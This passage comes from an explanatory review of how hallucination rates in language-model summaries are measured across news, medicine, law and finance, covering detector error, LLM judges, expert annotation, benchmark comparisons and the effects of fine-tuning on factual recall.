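In finance, the reported failures are mostly missed errors. *K-FinHallu* (2026) tested detectors on planted errors in conversations about Korean financial documents. Leading models were competent at judging whether an answer contained a hallucination, but models of every size had trouble with errors that slightly altered a financial term. An 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for the task matched or beat the leading models. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) found that common strict metrics substantially understated hallucination in models adapted to finance, where an invented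 figure can look plausible.

### How detector error can pass for a domain effect

Suppose a summariser gets 2% of its claims wrong in both news and medicine, and a detector catches 80% of the wrong claims in both. The detector also wrongly flags 5% of the correct claims in news and 15% in medicine, where more of the wording is unfamiliar. The table shows the measured rates, calculated in the same way as for FaithJudge.

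| | News | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims caught, as a share of all claims | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Correct claims flagged, as a share of all claims | 4.9% | 14.7% |
| Measured hallucination rate, by claim | 6.5% | 16.3% |
| Share of flags that are right | 25% | 10% |

The summariser appears to hallucinate two and a half times as often in medicine as in news, although its behaviour has not changed. Most of the flags are false alarms, so if the detector caught 30% of the wrong claims instead of 80%, the measured rate in news would fall only from 6.5% to 5.5%.

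An evaluator who knows the detector's error rates can work back to the true rate r:

r = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

Here s is the share of wrong claims caught, and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of correct claims flagged. With the medical false-alarm rate of 15%, the formula gives the correct error rate of 2%. Using the news rate of 5% instead would put the error rate for the medical claims at 15%. The correction therefore works only if experts have checked a sample from the same domain.

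Low measured hallucination rates also need careful interpretation. *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) reports that, in a 2026 competition to write notes from such conversations, a language-model judge labelled between 0.08% and 0.41% of the leading systems' claims as hallucinations. The judge flagged so few claims that it can't have raised many false alarms, but these figures don't measure how many hallucinations it missed. If it caught one in ten, the lowest rate would be 0.8% rather than 0.08%.

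DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, had five language models score the same answers from two versions of a coach for dental hygiene students. One of the five flagged hallucinations that the other four did not. No dental expert had graded the answers, so there was no way to tell whether that model was oversensitive or the others had missed real hallucinations.

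### Four scores for the same medical summaries

Afzal, Vladika and Matthes (2025), in *FActBench*, measured how much the method matters in medicine. Six models wrote the texts: GPT-4o mini, two sizes of Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and Gemma 2 9B. They had four tasks:

- summarising 1,000 PubMed articles
- summarising 1,000 biomedical articles from the publisher PLOS for lay readers
- answering 1,130 biomedical questions from passages that people had selected
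- answering the same questions from memory

Software split each text into atomic claims, which four methods then checked. The first was ordinary FActScore, with Wikipedia as the only reference. The second used GPT-4o mini as a judge, prompted to reason step by step, and the third used an entailment classifier. Both checked each claim against the source document first, and if it failed, looked for support in Wikipedia. The fourth method accepted a claim only if both the judge and the classifier did.

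Eight people with a medical background scored 80 of the texts, 20 from each task, for factual correctness on a scale from 1 to 100. Two of them scored each text, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.75.

| Task | FActScore | Judge | Entailment | Judge and entailment | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 54.8 | 96.9 | 85.4 | 83.5 | 84.0 |
| Lay summaries | 52.5 | 97.6 | 91.1 | 88.9 | 88.7 |
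| Answers from passages | 38.4 | 100.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 87.3 |
| Answers from memory | 71.3 | 88.2 | 31.6 | 31.3 | 62.7 |

The four methods gave rates of unsupported claims of 45%, 3%, 15% and 17% for the ordinary summaries. FActScore's rate of 45% is probably so high because it checks claims against Wikipedia, which seldom reports the results of a single study, so a claim that correctly repeats the article being summarised still counts as unsupported.

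The combined method came closest to the experts on both kinds of summary, and Afzal and colleagues recommend it as the most reliable. The evidence for that is thin, because they compared averages over only 20 texts per task, in which opposite mistakes can cancel out. The experts also gave an overall impression of each text, which is not the same as a share of claims. When the models answered from passages, the judge accepted every claim, so combining it with the classifier changed nothing.

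When models answered from memory (closed-book generation), the combined score was half the experts' score. A good answer may contain true statements that appear in neither the selected passages nor the retrieved parts of Wikipedia, and the combined score rejects these because both checks must approve a statement. The recommendation therefore doesn't extend to closed-book generation, where FActScore came closest to the experts' score.

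The ranking of models also depended on the method. On the full set of PubMed summaries, the entailment classifier ranked the smaller Llama 3.1 first of six, the judge ranked it fifth and FActScore ranked it last. FActScore ranked Gemma 2 first, while the other two methods ranked it last. A hospital choosing a summariser could therefore have reached opposite conclusions from the same summaries, depending on the method it used. The benchmark contained no news articles, so it can't show whether the methods would disagree less on general text.

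### Whether a valid inference counts

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a hallucination. Doctors often record a consultation in a SOAP note, which has four parts: what the patient reports (subjective), what the doctor finds (objective), an assessment and a plan. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) argue that requiring literal support is the wrong standard for such notes. They work for Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software.

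In the main example, a patient describes burning pain after meals and says he takes Zestril for blood pressure and ibuprofen every day for his knee. The doctor orders a test for the bacterium that causes ulcers. The model's note describes the pain as "postprandial", lists Zestril under its generic name, lisinopril, and gives peptic ulcer disease as a diagnosis, though the doctor never names it aloud. A judge told to accept only explicit statements flagged all three. Most clinicians would accept them. A developer who trained a model to pass that judge's check could end up with notes that omit the diagnosis.

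Vachhani and colleagues wrote a prompt for a second judge, telling it to accept paraphrases, equivalent drug names and inferences a trained clinician would draw. The second judge still rejects statements that contradict the conversation or have no basis in it, such as an invented family history. It could also consult standard medical vocabularies. Across notes on 100 consultations, the literal judge found a mean hallucination rate by claim of 35.2%, the second judge found 9.1%, and human annotators found 10.4%.

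These averages do not show that the second judge and the annotators flagged the same claims. The printed example is also less reassuring than the totals. The note gives the patient's age as 54, but nobody mentions his age in the transcript. It also records a "15 pack-year history" of smoking. For someone who smoked for 15 years, that means a pack a day, but he never stated that amount. Neither detail appears in the published breakdown of claims from this case. The two fabrications that the breakdown lists, a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides, are not in the printed note.

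Other claims the second judge accepted are open to dispute. It allowed a plan to consider a specialist referral, on the grounds that guidelines recommend one if symptoms persist. The doctor had not mentioned a referral, but a colleague reading the note would assume the doctor had. The judge also accepted "alert, in no acute distress" as a standard phrase for a patient with normal vital signs, though the transcript contains no vital signs.

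Stock phrases like this are the best argument for strictness. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, report that two of three commercial note-writing products described physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations. An examination may be routine for the patient's complaint, but a note that records one is false if it did not take place. They also describe notes that state a doctor's guess as fact, such as one that records "i think you've got a little contusion" as a definite diagnosis.

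That last example came from notes by clinicians, which makes it harder to use human practice as the standard. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections, allowing valid paraphrases, and found that every note had at least one material discrepancy with the transcript. Notes averaged 10.7 discrepancies in one collection and 7.1 in the other, and many of these were omissions.

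A single rule for judging unsupported content probably won't work for the whole note. Replacing the brand name Zestril with the generic name lisinopril adds no new information. An inferred diagnosis is useful if the note presents it as a possibility for the doctor to confirm. But examination findings and referrals record what someone did or decided, and medical plausibility can't establish that. Evaluators could count inferences separately from other unsupported claims, much as Bao and colleagues separated benign hallucinations from unwanted ones. Readers could then apply the standard that suits their use.

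### Plain-language summaries of trials

Summaries for patients raise a similar problem, since explaining a technical term usually means adding information that is not in the source. In *FactPICO*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2024) had two fifth-year medical students assess 345 plain-language summaries of 115 abstracts on randomised trials. GPT-4, Llama 2 and Alpaca, an early open model, each summarised every abstract. The students rated from 1 to 4 how accurately each summary described the patients, the treatment, the comparison, the outcomes measured and the results. They judged added information separately.

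Some additions were helpful, such as GPT-4's explanation that whiplash is an injury from a sudden jerk of the head. Others were false, such as one Llama 2 made to an abstract about whether raloxifene protects the bones of diabetes-prone rats. The abstract only described the study, but Llama 2 wrote that the drug can help prevent diabetes from causing weak bones. In all, the students marked 57 false additions by Llama 2, 53 by GPT-4 and 8 by Alpaca, which mostly shortened the abstracts without rewording them.

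GPT-4 itself was the best automatic evaluator. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the students' average ratings, or 0.63 when it first extracted the key elements of the trial. QAFactEval and QuestEval both reached 0.41, and three smaller language models reached no more than 0.12. QAFactEval's correlation is well above the 0.09 that Ramprasad and colleagues found on PubMed papers. The difference fits their suspicion that a shortage of errors lowered the earlier figure, although the students' ratings also covered missing information.

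QAFactEval seems to have penalised plain language. It gave Alpaca's summaries an average of 3.7 out of 5 and GPT-4's 2.0, while the students rated them almost equally, at 3.5 and 3.3 out of 4. A metric that rewards closeness to the original wording will give higher scores to the summaries that patients find hardest to read.

Joseph and colleagues did not test whether the metrics could distinguish true additions from false ones, which requires knowledge from outside the abstract. *PlainQAFact* (2025) introduced a metric that retrieves such knowledge. On summaries with added explanations, it outperformed competing metrics in the FareBio collection, but an existing metric, AlignScore, outperformed it in FactPICO.

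Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, check claims against a database of medical terms and the relations between them. Their scores correlated at 0.61 with the expert ratings in FactPICO and at 0.70 with clinicians' ratings of answers to medical questions. The method excludes any claim whose terms are missing from the database. It also measures factuality instead of faithfulness, so a summary could misreport a trial and still score well if the false result agreed with established medicine.

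### Recent tests of language-model judges

Language models now do much of this checking. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies that used them as judges. Where studies reported a comparison with experts, the medians were 83% for agreement, 0.78 for agreement corrected for chance and 0.69 for correlation. These figures cover tasks from counselling to image quality, so they are not estimates of how well judges detect hallucinations. They also depend on the choice of reference. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority only 51%.

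LLM judges have done best on narrow tasks with explicit criteria. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93% agreement with doctors when a judge sorted answers to questions about surgery into four categories. *Artificial Authority*, a review, describes a study by Croxford and colleagues in which o3-mini's ratings of patient record summaries closely matched those of clinicians (0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). The model took 22 seconds per summary and the clinicians about ten minutes. In law, *LexAgentHallu* (2026) reports close agreement between its judge and three qualified Chinese legal experts, who labelled 2,391 items.

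Results are worse when the task is specifically to find hallucinations. *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries* reports a consistency of only 0.37 to 0.55 between six open models and radiologists on radiology summaries. The models missed real hallucinations and reported ones that did not exist. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) tested GPT judges on mental health chatbots and found that they caught 9.3% of the hallucinations in one dataset and 1.6% in another.

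Moderate agreement also occurs outside specialised text. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) measured agreement with experts about the factual consistency of news summaries at 0.64 for Gemma 3 and 0.53 for Qwen 3.5. The studies used different judges and statistics, so comparing them can't show how much of the error in medicine is due to the domain.

Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, tested six open models on German hospital documents. In letters to cancer patients, the judges caught between 13% and 90% of clinically harmful errors, depending on the model and prompt. MedGemma, a model adapted to medicine, had the lowest figure, so specialised training does not guarantee a better detector. The judge that caught 90% had the lowest overall agreement with the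 experts, at 0.52, while the median across judges was about 0.84. When most passages are sound, a judge can score high on overall agreement, as on ordinary accuracy, and still miss errors.

Pakull and colleagues also examined the effect of replacing the expert panel with model judges. The ratings changed category in 57% of cases, and the preferred summary changed in 42% of the comparisons between two discharge summaries. All six models were biased towards summaries by other models over those by doctors, which could distort any comparison between a summariser and human writers.

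Omissions remain especially hard to detect. Fox and colleagues made pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error and measured how often a judge scored the flawed note lower, where 50% is chance. Eight judge designs did so for 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was added or altered content, but for only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Rewording the prompt and taking votes did not make omission detection usable. Detection improved when the judge listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two versions of this method detected 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones.

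## How often summaries of specialised text contain hallucinations

Ramprasad and colleagues had experts check summaries of news, medical papers and statutes, and the experts found the most hallucinations in the news summaries. This is the opposite of what we would expect if unfamiliar subjects caused hallucinations in summaries as they do in answers from memory. Later tests on larger collections found more hallucinations in summaries of long and complex documents, and much specialised text is long and complex. A document's length and difficulty may therefore matter more than its subject, although the published comparisons don't separate these causes well.

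### Expert error counts in news, law and medicine

Ramprasad and colleagues made this comparison with the same 100 summaries per domain that they used to test automatic metrics. GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL had written the summaries after being simply asked to summarise each document. The two experts in each domain accepted anything that a reader could readily infer from the source. In a second round, they classified the errors and searched the web to check whether added information was true.

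The table gives averages per document or summary, with both models combined.

| | News | Legal bills | PubMed papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences in the source | 26.4 | 78.4 | 80.0 |
| Sentences in the summary | 3.4 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Summary sentences with an error | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Share of summary sentences with an error | 12.8% | 10.6% | 4.0% |

Flan-T5 made more errors than GPT-3.5, but the pattern across domains was similar for both.

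The gap of about nine points between news and medicine is too large to be an accident of sampling, since the margin of error is roughly four points with 340 to 400 summary sentences per domain. The gap between news and law is only two points, with a margin of nearly five, so the study does not establish that news is worse than law. Both margins should be somewhat wider, because errors in the same summary are not independent.

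The kinds of error differed too. News summaries had more extrinsic errors, while errors in the medical and legal summaries more often came from misrepresenting a concept in the source. On an unfamiliar subject, a model may therefore misrepresent the source more often but add unsupported content less often, and a single hallucination rate would not show this difference.

Two linguists classified the same sentence in one news summary differently. The article reported that *Neurotribes*, a book on autism, had won the Samuel Johnson Prize, and it gave the author's surname, Silberman. The summary called him Jeffrey Silberman, but his first name was Steve. One linguist marked the sentence as an extrinsic error because of the first name. The other marked it as intrinsic because it said the award was for the best book in the English language, which the linguist considered an exaggeration. Ramprasad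 and colleagues put such cases in a "mixed" category, which was most common in news.

The experts' labels contain some noise. In another published example, both linguists marked a sentence about Loretta Lynch's nomination as US attorney general, although the source text printed beside it contains that sentence word for word. One of them wrongly objected that the source did not mention the year of the nomination.

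In medicine, the two doctors gave the same label to 93% of sentences, but their agreement corrected for chance was only 0.11. They disagreed on 7% of sentences, close to the 7.7% expected if each had marked about 4% at random, so they must rarely have marked the same sentence. Ramprasad and colleagues attribute the low corrected figure to the rarity of errors, which does make the statistic unstable. But if each doctor missed errors that the other found, the true error rate in medicine is higher than 4%. Corrected agreement was also low for bills, at 0.17, compared with 0.65 for news.

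### Copying and stored knowledge as explanations

Ramprasad and colleagues offer two explanations for the result, and both could be true. The first is copying, since a sentence taken whole from the source can't introduce a new fact. Summaries of PubMed papers, especially those by Flan-T5, copied the most from their sources, as measured by shared three-word sequences. Copying was otherwise similar across domains, so it could explain the low rate in medicine but would explain little about the result in law.

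The second explanation is that the models' training data contained more about the news topics, which gave the models more to add. To test this, Ramprasad and colleagues gave each model only a document's title and asked for an overview of the topic. They measured how much of the original document's wording the overview reproduced in the same order. Both models reproduced a larger share of the wording for news articles than for bills or papers. A search of C4, a web corpus used to train the T5 models, also returned more pages for the news topics.

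The overview test favours short documents. A 300-word overview can reproduce at most 60% of a 500-word news article but only 20% of a 1,500-word bill, even if the model knows both subjects equally well. The news articles had about a third as many sentences as the other documents, so some of the model's apparent familiarity with them may be due to their length. The C4 search avoids this problem, but the researchers chose its search terms by hand.

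Neither test connects familiarity to errors within a domain. If stored knowledge causes the additions, summaries of stories about famous people should contain more of them than summaries of stories about obscure people. Without that comparison, the only evidence is a difference among three domains, which could be explained by anything else that sets news apart. For example, training data includes many news summaries, and the models may have learned from examples like the BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues examined to add details. Ramprasad and colleagues present their explanation as speculation that needs further work.

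The sample also limits what can be concluded about medicine. To fit the models' input limits, the researchers used only documents shorter than 4,096 tokens. About 22,000 news articles, 3,000 bills and 200 PubMed papers qualified, so the sampled papers were probably shorter and simpler than most. The researchers tried only one prompt, and both models are now old. Checking 100 summaries in each domain cost about $3,000, which helps explain why larger studies usually replace experts with software.

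### Rates on long and complex documents

Vectara runs the best-known public ranking of language models by how often their summaries contain hallucinations. It also sells software to detect and correct hallucinations, and scores the summaries with its own commercial detector, HHEM. The hallucination rate is the share of *summaries* that HHEM flags as containing hallucinations. In November 2025 the company replaced its collection of 1,000 articles with one of more than 7,700, covering technology, stocks, sports, science, politics, medicine, law, finance, education and business. The articles are up to 32,000 tokens long.

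Hallucination rates were much higher on the new collection than on the old one. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then just released, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all had rates above 10%. Vectara had also changed the prompt, so the new documents may not account for the whole increase.

Every model whose results Vectara broke down by difficulty hallucinated more often on the 3,939 articles classed as complex than on the 3,792 classed as simple. Vectara's announcement gives an example of each class but no definition. The simple example is a first-person magazine-style piece about panic attacks. The complex one comes from the reference manual for an electronic device and explains which pins determine the order in which the device tries to start up. These texts differ in subject, vocabulary and structure, and a model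 has probably seen far more writing about panic attacks, so the result can't show which difference causes the extra errors. The gap could also come from the detector, which may wrongly reject more correct sentences when the text is technical.

Summaries of longer articles also had higher hallucination rates, but the rate would rise somewhat even if models got the same share of claims wrong at every article length. Vectara's prompt limits a summary to 20% of the article's length, so a longer article allows a longer summary, with more claims that could be wrong. Measuring errors per claim would show whether models are less accurate on longer articles.

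Vectara reports that the differences in hallucination rate between its ten subject categories were fairly consistent across models. It shows these differences only in a chart, without printed figures, and doesn't adjust for the length or complexity of the articles in each category. If its legal articles tend to be longer and more complex than its sports articles, a higher rate for law would not show that legal subject matter causes hallucinations. Outsiders can't check whether the articles differ in this way, because Vectara keeps them private to stop developers from training or tuning models on them.

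The high rates for reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, need similar caution. Vectara instructs the model not to infer anything, and a model that has reasoned about a passage may be more likely to include its inferences. This is a guess, and another test by the same company does not clearly show that reasoning models hallucinate more. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists rates of 6.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 9.8% for a version of DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models, compared with 15.9% for GPT-4o and 16.4% for Llama 3.3 70B, which are not. These figures are shares of responses that the FaithJudge method flagged, and the responses include answers to questions and descriptions of data as well as summaries.

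### Clinical notes and trial summaries

The lowest well-documented rate in medicine comes from clinical notes. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had clinicians check 12,999 sentences and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. They classed 44% of these as major, meaning they could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment. The researchers were affiliated with Tortus AI, a London company, and the notes came from their own system, which they revised during testing.

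A hallucination rate of 1.47% per sentence can still affect many notes. If errors were independent, 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one hallucination, and about 18% would contain a major one. Both figures would be lower if errors cluster in particular notes.

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summarisation, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for published hallucination rates, so the figure from Asgari and colleagues is the lowest in the range. The checklist also describes Bednarczyk and colleagues' review of 30 studies. Only two of those studies tested a system on data from an institution or population not used in its development, and only one analysed the risks to patients. Half used data from intensive care units, and 87% used only English text, so even the middle of the range may not apply to an ordinary clinic.

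*Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* examined reports on thrombectomy, a procedure to remove a clot from an artery in the brain. Four of the fine-tuned models had hallucination rates of 23% to 25%, apparently counted by report. In 45% of the hallucinations the model gave the wrong side of the body, and in another 31% it gave the wrong reopened vessel. The researchers suggest that the models combined terms incorrectly because these reports repeat the words for left and right and use many similar names for segments of vessels, such as M1, A1 and P2. If so, most of the errors came from confusing details in the source, much like the misrepresented concepts that Ramprasad and colleagues' experts found in medicine and law.

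Summaries of clinical trials seem to contain unsupported claims much more often than clinical notes. Williams (2026, *Faithful by Design*) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the records of 200 completed trials in cancer, mental health and type 2 diabetes. For each trial, each model wrote three summaries of 150 to 200 words, one for doctors, one for patients and one for insurers and other payers, making 1,800 in all. Williams prompted the models to use only the trial record and to acknowledge missing data.

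One annotator compared 51 of the summaries with their records and scored each summary on six aspects, using 1 for a clear violation, 2 for a minor problem and 3 for fully faithful. Unsupported claims had the worst average, 1.55. Factual accuracy, mainly the correctness of numbers, averaged 2.29. Selective reporting averaged 2.71, and the handling of statistical claims averaged 2.73.

Williams does not convert these averages into a hallucination rate, but they imply a range for it. An average of 1.55 for unsupported claims means that 45% of the annotated summaries scored 1 if all the others scored 2, or 73% if all the others scored 3. Between 45% and 73% of the summaries therefore contained a clear violation.

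The error rate is higher than for the clinical notes even when both are expressed per sentence. A summary of this length might have nine sentences. If errors occur independently, between 6% and 13% of sentences would have to be wrong for 45% to 73% of such summaries to contain at least one error. That is at least four times the rate that Asgari and colleagues found. The task may explain part of the difference, because a clinical note mostly records what people said, while a trial summary has to explain what results mean, often from a terse record. A model may add a drug's mechanism or a clinical benefit that the record does not mention. The stricter figure also depends on one person's judgement of 51 summaries.

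Williams also scored all 1,800 summaries with an entailment classifier, but these scores do not show how common unsupported claims were, because their correlation with the annotator's ratings for such claims was only −0.06. On average, the classifier gave the summaries' sentences a probability of 0.16 to 0.25 of following from the trial record, depending on the model. If these probabilities were accurate, most of the sentences would be unsupported.

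Scores were similar for all three intended audiences, though summaries for patients did slightly worse on unsupported claims, perhaps because plain language requires more paraphrase and inference. The summaries for each audience were based on the same trial records, so differences in the subject or difficulty of the sources cannot have hidden a larger effect.

### Law and finance

In law, the attorneys' figure of 10.6% of sentences describes models from 2023 or earlier. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models, but it compares them with human writers instead of counting hallucinations. Five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, summarised EU legal texts in 24 languages, science papers, sets of news articles, recorded academic talks and Chinese fiction. Three crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 5 without knowing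 who had written it.

Across the five collections, human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than each model's on faithfulness and informativeness. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than the human writers on coherence. When software checked individual claims against outside sources, the human summaries again scored higher, by 0.04 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Current models evidently still have room to improve on specialised text, but an average over such different collections can't show whether they are worse at law than at news. As the researchers acknowledge, web searches may also miss the sources needed to confirm a claim about an EU regulation. This would lower the scores of both human and model summaries.

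Financial summaries are even harder to compare with those in other domains, because the available tests define and label errors differently. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), GPT-4.1 checked each summary of a financial text twice, and the summary counted as a hallucination if either check found one. This rule catches more flawed summaries than a single check would, but it also wrongly flags more sound ones. If each check independently caught 60% of the flawed summaries and wrongly flagged 5% of the sound ones, using both would catch 84% and wrongly flag nearly 10%.

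The test also uses a broad definition of hallucination. Its ten error types include dropped qualifications and over-generalisation, as well as wrong numbers, swapped company names and invented causes. Ramprasad and colleagues' experts had no separate category for over-generalisation and recorded it under "other". A summary that turned "revenue may fall in Europe" into "revenue will fall" would clearly count as a hallucination in the financial test, but an expert in the earlier study might not have marked it as an error.

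The 240 samples in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* combine synthetic passages with real financial texts. The researchers chose them to study how models invent numbers after financial training, and note that everyday documents are more varied. Neither test reliably estimates how often a general model's summary of a document such as an annual report contains a hallucination.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

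A difference in the complexity of documents can easily be mistaken for an effect of their subject. Suppose a model hallucinates in 4% of its summaries of simple documents and 12% of its summaries of complex ones, whatever the subject. If an evaluator collects 100 documents from each of two domains, and one set contains more complex documents, the model will probably hallucinate more often on that set even though the subject has no effect.

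| | Simple documents | Complex documents | Summaries with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 80 | 20 | 5.6% |
| Law | 20 | 80 | 10.4% |

The model seems almost twice as unreliable on legal documents, although it does equally well on legal and news documents of the same complexity. To avoid this distortion, the evaluator could match simple legal documents with simple news articles and complex with complex, or give each class the same weight in both domains. Complexity would need a definition that doesn't depend on subject, such as how many separate passages a reader must combine to understand the main point. If unusual vocabulary made a document count as complex, matching on complexity would remove part of the domain effect that the evaluator wanted to measure.

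Comparisons between domains should match the length of both the source documents and the summaries. Ramprasad and colleagues' summaries were of similar length in all three domains, which makes their error counts easier to compare. Their specialised documents were about three times as long as their news articles, but the summaries of them contained fewer errors, so whatever made those summaries more faithful outweighed any effect of the longer sources. However, all the documents were short by current standards, and the problems Vectara found may appear only in much longer ones.

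Copying is part of the model's behaviour, so it should be treated differently from properties of the document. Ramprasad and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar subjects may cause models to copy more. If so, comparing only summaries with the same amount of copying would hide an effect of the domain. A hospital that wants to know how many errors to expect should let the model copy as it normally would and report how much it copied. A researcher who wants to know whether models understand medicine as well as news could ask them to summarise texts from both domains in new words.

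The instructions and the treatment of additions must also match. In the study by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, the prompt for science papers invited the model to explain technical terms, while the other four prompts forbade outside information. When the researchers checked summaries only against the source, the human summaries of science papers scored below the models' average. Their scores recovered once the check allowed outside knowledge. An evaluator who used a source-only check for every collection would have penalised the science writers for following their instructions.

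Annotators also agree with each other less in some domains than in others, even when they use the same rules. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used 25 documents from each of six domains: news, medical papers, government reports, interviews, meetings and booking conversations. Three crowd workers checked every summary sentence. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.67 for news but 0.46 for medical papers, the lowest of the six. Less reliable labels make it harder to tell whether a difference between two domains is real.

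The checking procedure affects the overall rate too. For each sentence, the workers in that study saw one AI system's argument that it was faithful, another's argument that it was not, and a third's verdict. The study found that six large language models from 2024 made errors in 11% to 17% of their English sentences. These rates are about the same as or higher than those Ramprasad and colleagues found for older models, but summarisers are unlikely to have got worse. The two studies used different documents, and an AI system that argues for an error in every sentence may help people notice errors they would otherwise miss, or persuade them to accept weak objections.

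Min, Lee and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison by translating all 150 documents into Chinese and asking for summaries in that language. The subject, facts and difficulty stayed nearly the same, yet the share of faithful sentences fell for every model with a reported score in both languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 89% to 83% and GPT-4o's from 86% to 78%. Translation errors or stricter Chinese-speaking annotators could account for some of the drop, but the result still suggests that the form of a text can affect faithfulness even when its content does not change.

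A similar design could test the effect of unfamiliar subjects within a specialised domain. Researchers could pair a bill on a widely discussed subject, such as abortion or gun control, with one of the same length and structure on an obscure subject, such as the licensing of well drillers. Attorneys would check both summaries by the same rules and record whether each error was a misreading of the bill or an addition to it. If stored knowledge leads models to add unsupported details, the summaries of bills on widely discussed subjects should contain more of them.

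## What training on specialised material does to a model's knowledge

An organisation can train a general model further on its own documents if the original training data included little like them. In controlled experiments, such training adds new facts slowly and can make a model worse at recalling facts it learned earlier. The damage depends on how long training lasts, which facts are new, and how much familiar material the developer includes. Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests in which models answer from memory, so it applies only partly to summaries.

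### Continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

Continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning use the same next-token loss as pretraining. Continued pretraining applies it to every token of the domain's documents, while supervised fine-tuning usually applies it only to the desired response. A chapter on heart failure therefore trains the model on every sentence, while a question about a heart drug with the answer "5 mg" trains it on two or three tokens.

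Continued pretraining also tends to use far more text than fine-tuning. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) used 7.3 million German medical documents, about 9.5 billion tokens, for continued pretraining. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) used only 3,468 prompts and responses to fine-tune a pretrained model to answer requests.

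Continued pretraining is better at adding facts and fine-tuning at changing behaviour, partly because a model seems to need to see a fact many times, in varied wording, to recall it reliably. A large corpus may repeat a fact hundreds of times, whereas a fine-tuning set often states it once. The same set can still teach a behaviour, such as answering briefly, because every example can demonstrate it.

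*Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) reports that continued pretraining raised accuracy on medical, legal and financial tests by 9.4% to 14.1%, while extra rounds of fine-tuning barely helped. These figures don't show whether the models also guessed less often.

### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured what happens when fine-tuning includes facts that a model did not learn in pretraining. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short questions generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts.

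To measure the model's knowledge of each answer, the researchers asked every question with ten prompts, each containing four randomly chosen worked examples. For each prompt, they recorded one answer generated by always picking the most probable token and 16 sampled at a temperature of 0.5. They used the resulting 170 answers to place the question in one of four categories.

| Category | Rule | Example | Share of questions |
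|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Most probable answer right with all ten prompts | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Most probable answer right with some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Most probable answer never right, but some sampled answers right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
| Unknown | No right answer in 170 | Where is Benedict located? | 36% |

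Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts, and fine-tuned the model for up to 50 epochs, or passes through the data. The test questions covered other facts, which the model could know only from pretraining, so the researchers treated a fall in test accuracy as a sign of more hallucination.

The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones, probably because a known fact needs only a small adjustment when the model already gives the right answer some probability. For an Unknown fact, it has to build a link between a name and an answer from a single short example. Accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones.

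As the model learned the remaining Unknown examples, test accuracy fell. A linear formula described the relationship well, explaining 86% of the variation in accuracy:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 · (Unknown examples learned / all examples)

If half the examples in a training set are Unknown, learning all of them should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5 = 4.15 percentage points. The measured drop was 4.2 points, from 43.0% with early stopping to 38.8% after 50 epochs. In this formula, an Unknown example that the model has not yet learned lowers accuracy only by taking the place of a known one.

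The formula alone can't establish that Unknown facts cause the loss of accuracy, because the model learns them late, when any other harm from long training would also appear. But when Gekhman and colleagues removed the Unknown examples and trained for 50 epochs, accuracy stayed close to its peak, which makes the causal reading more convincing.

The harm also extended to question types absent from the training set. On seven such types, the coefficients were 3.2 for Known examples and −3.0 for Unknown examples. Training on the locations of unfamiliar places could therefore make the model worse at naming the founders of familiar companies.

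### Early stopping and filtering

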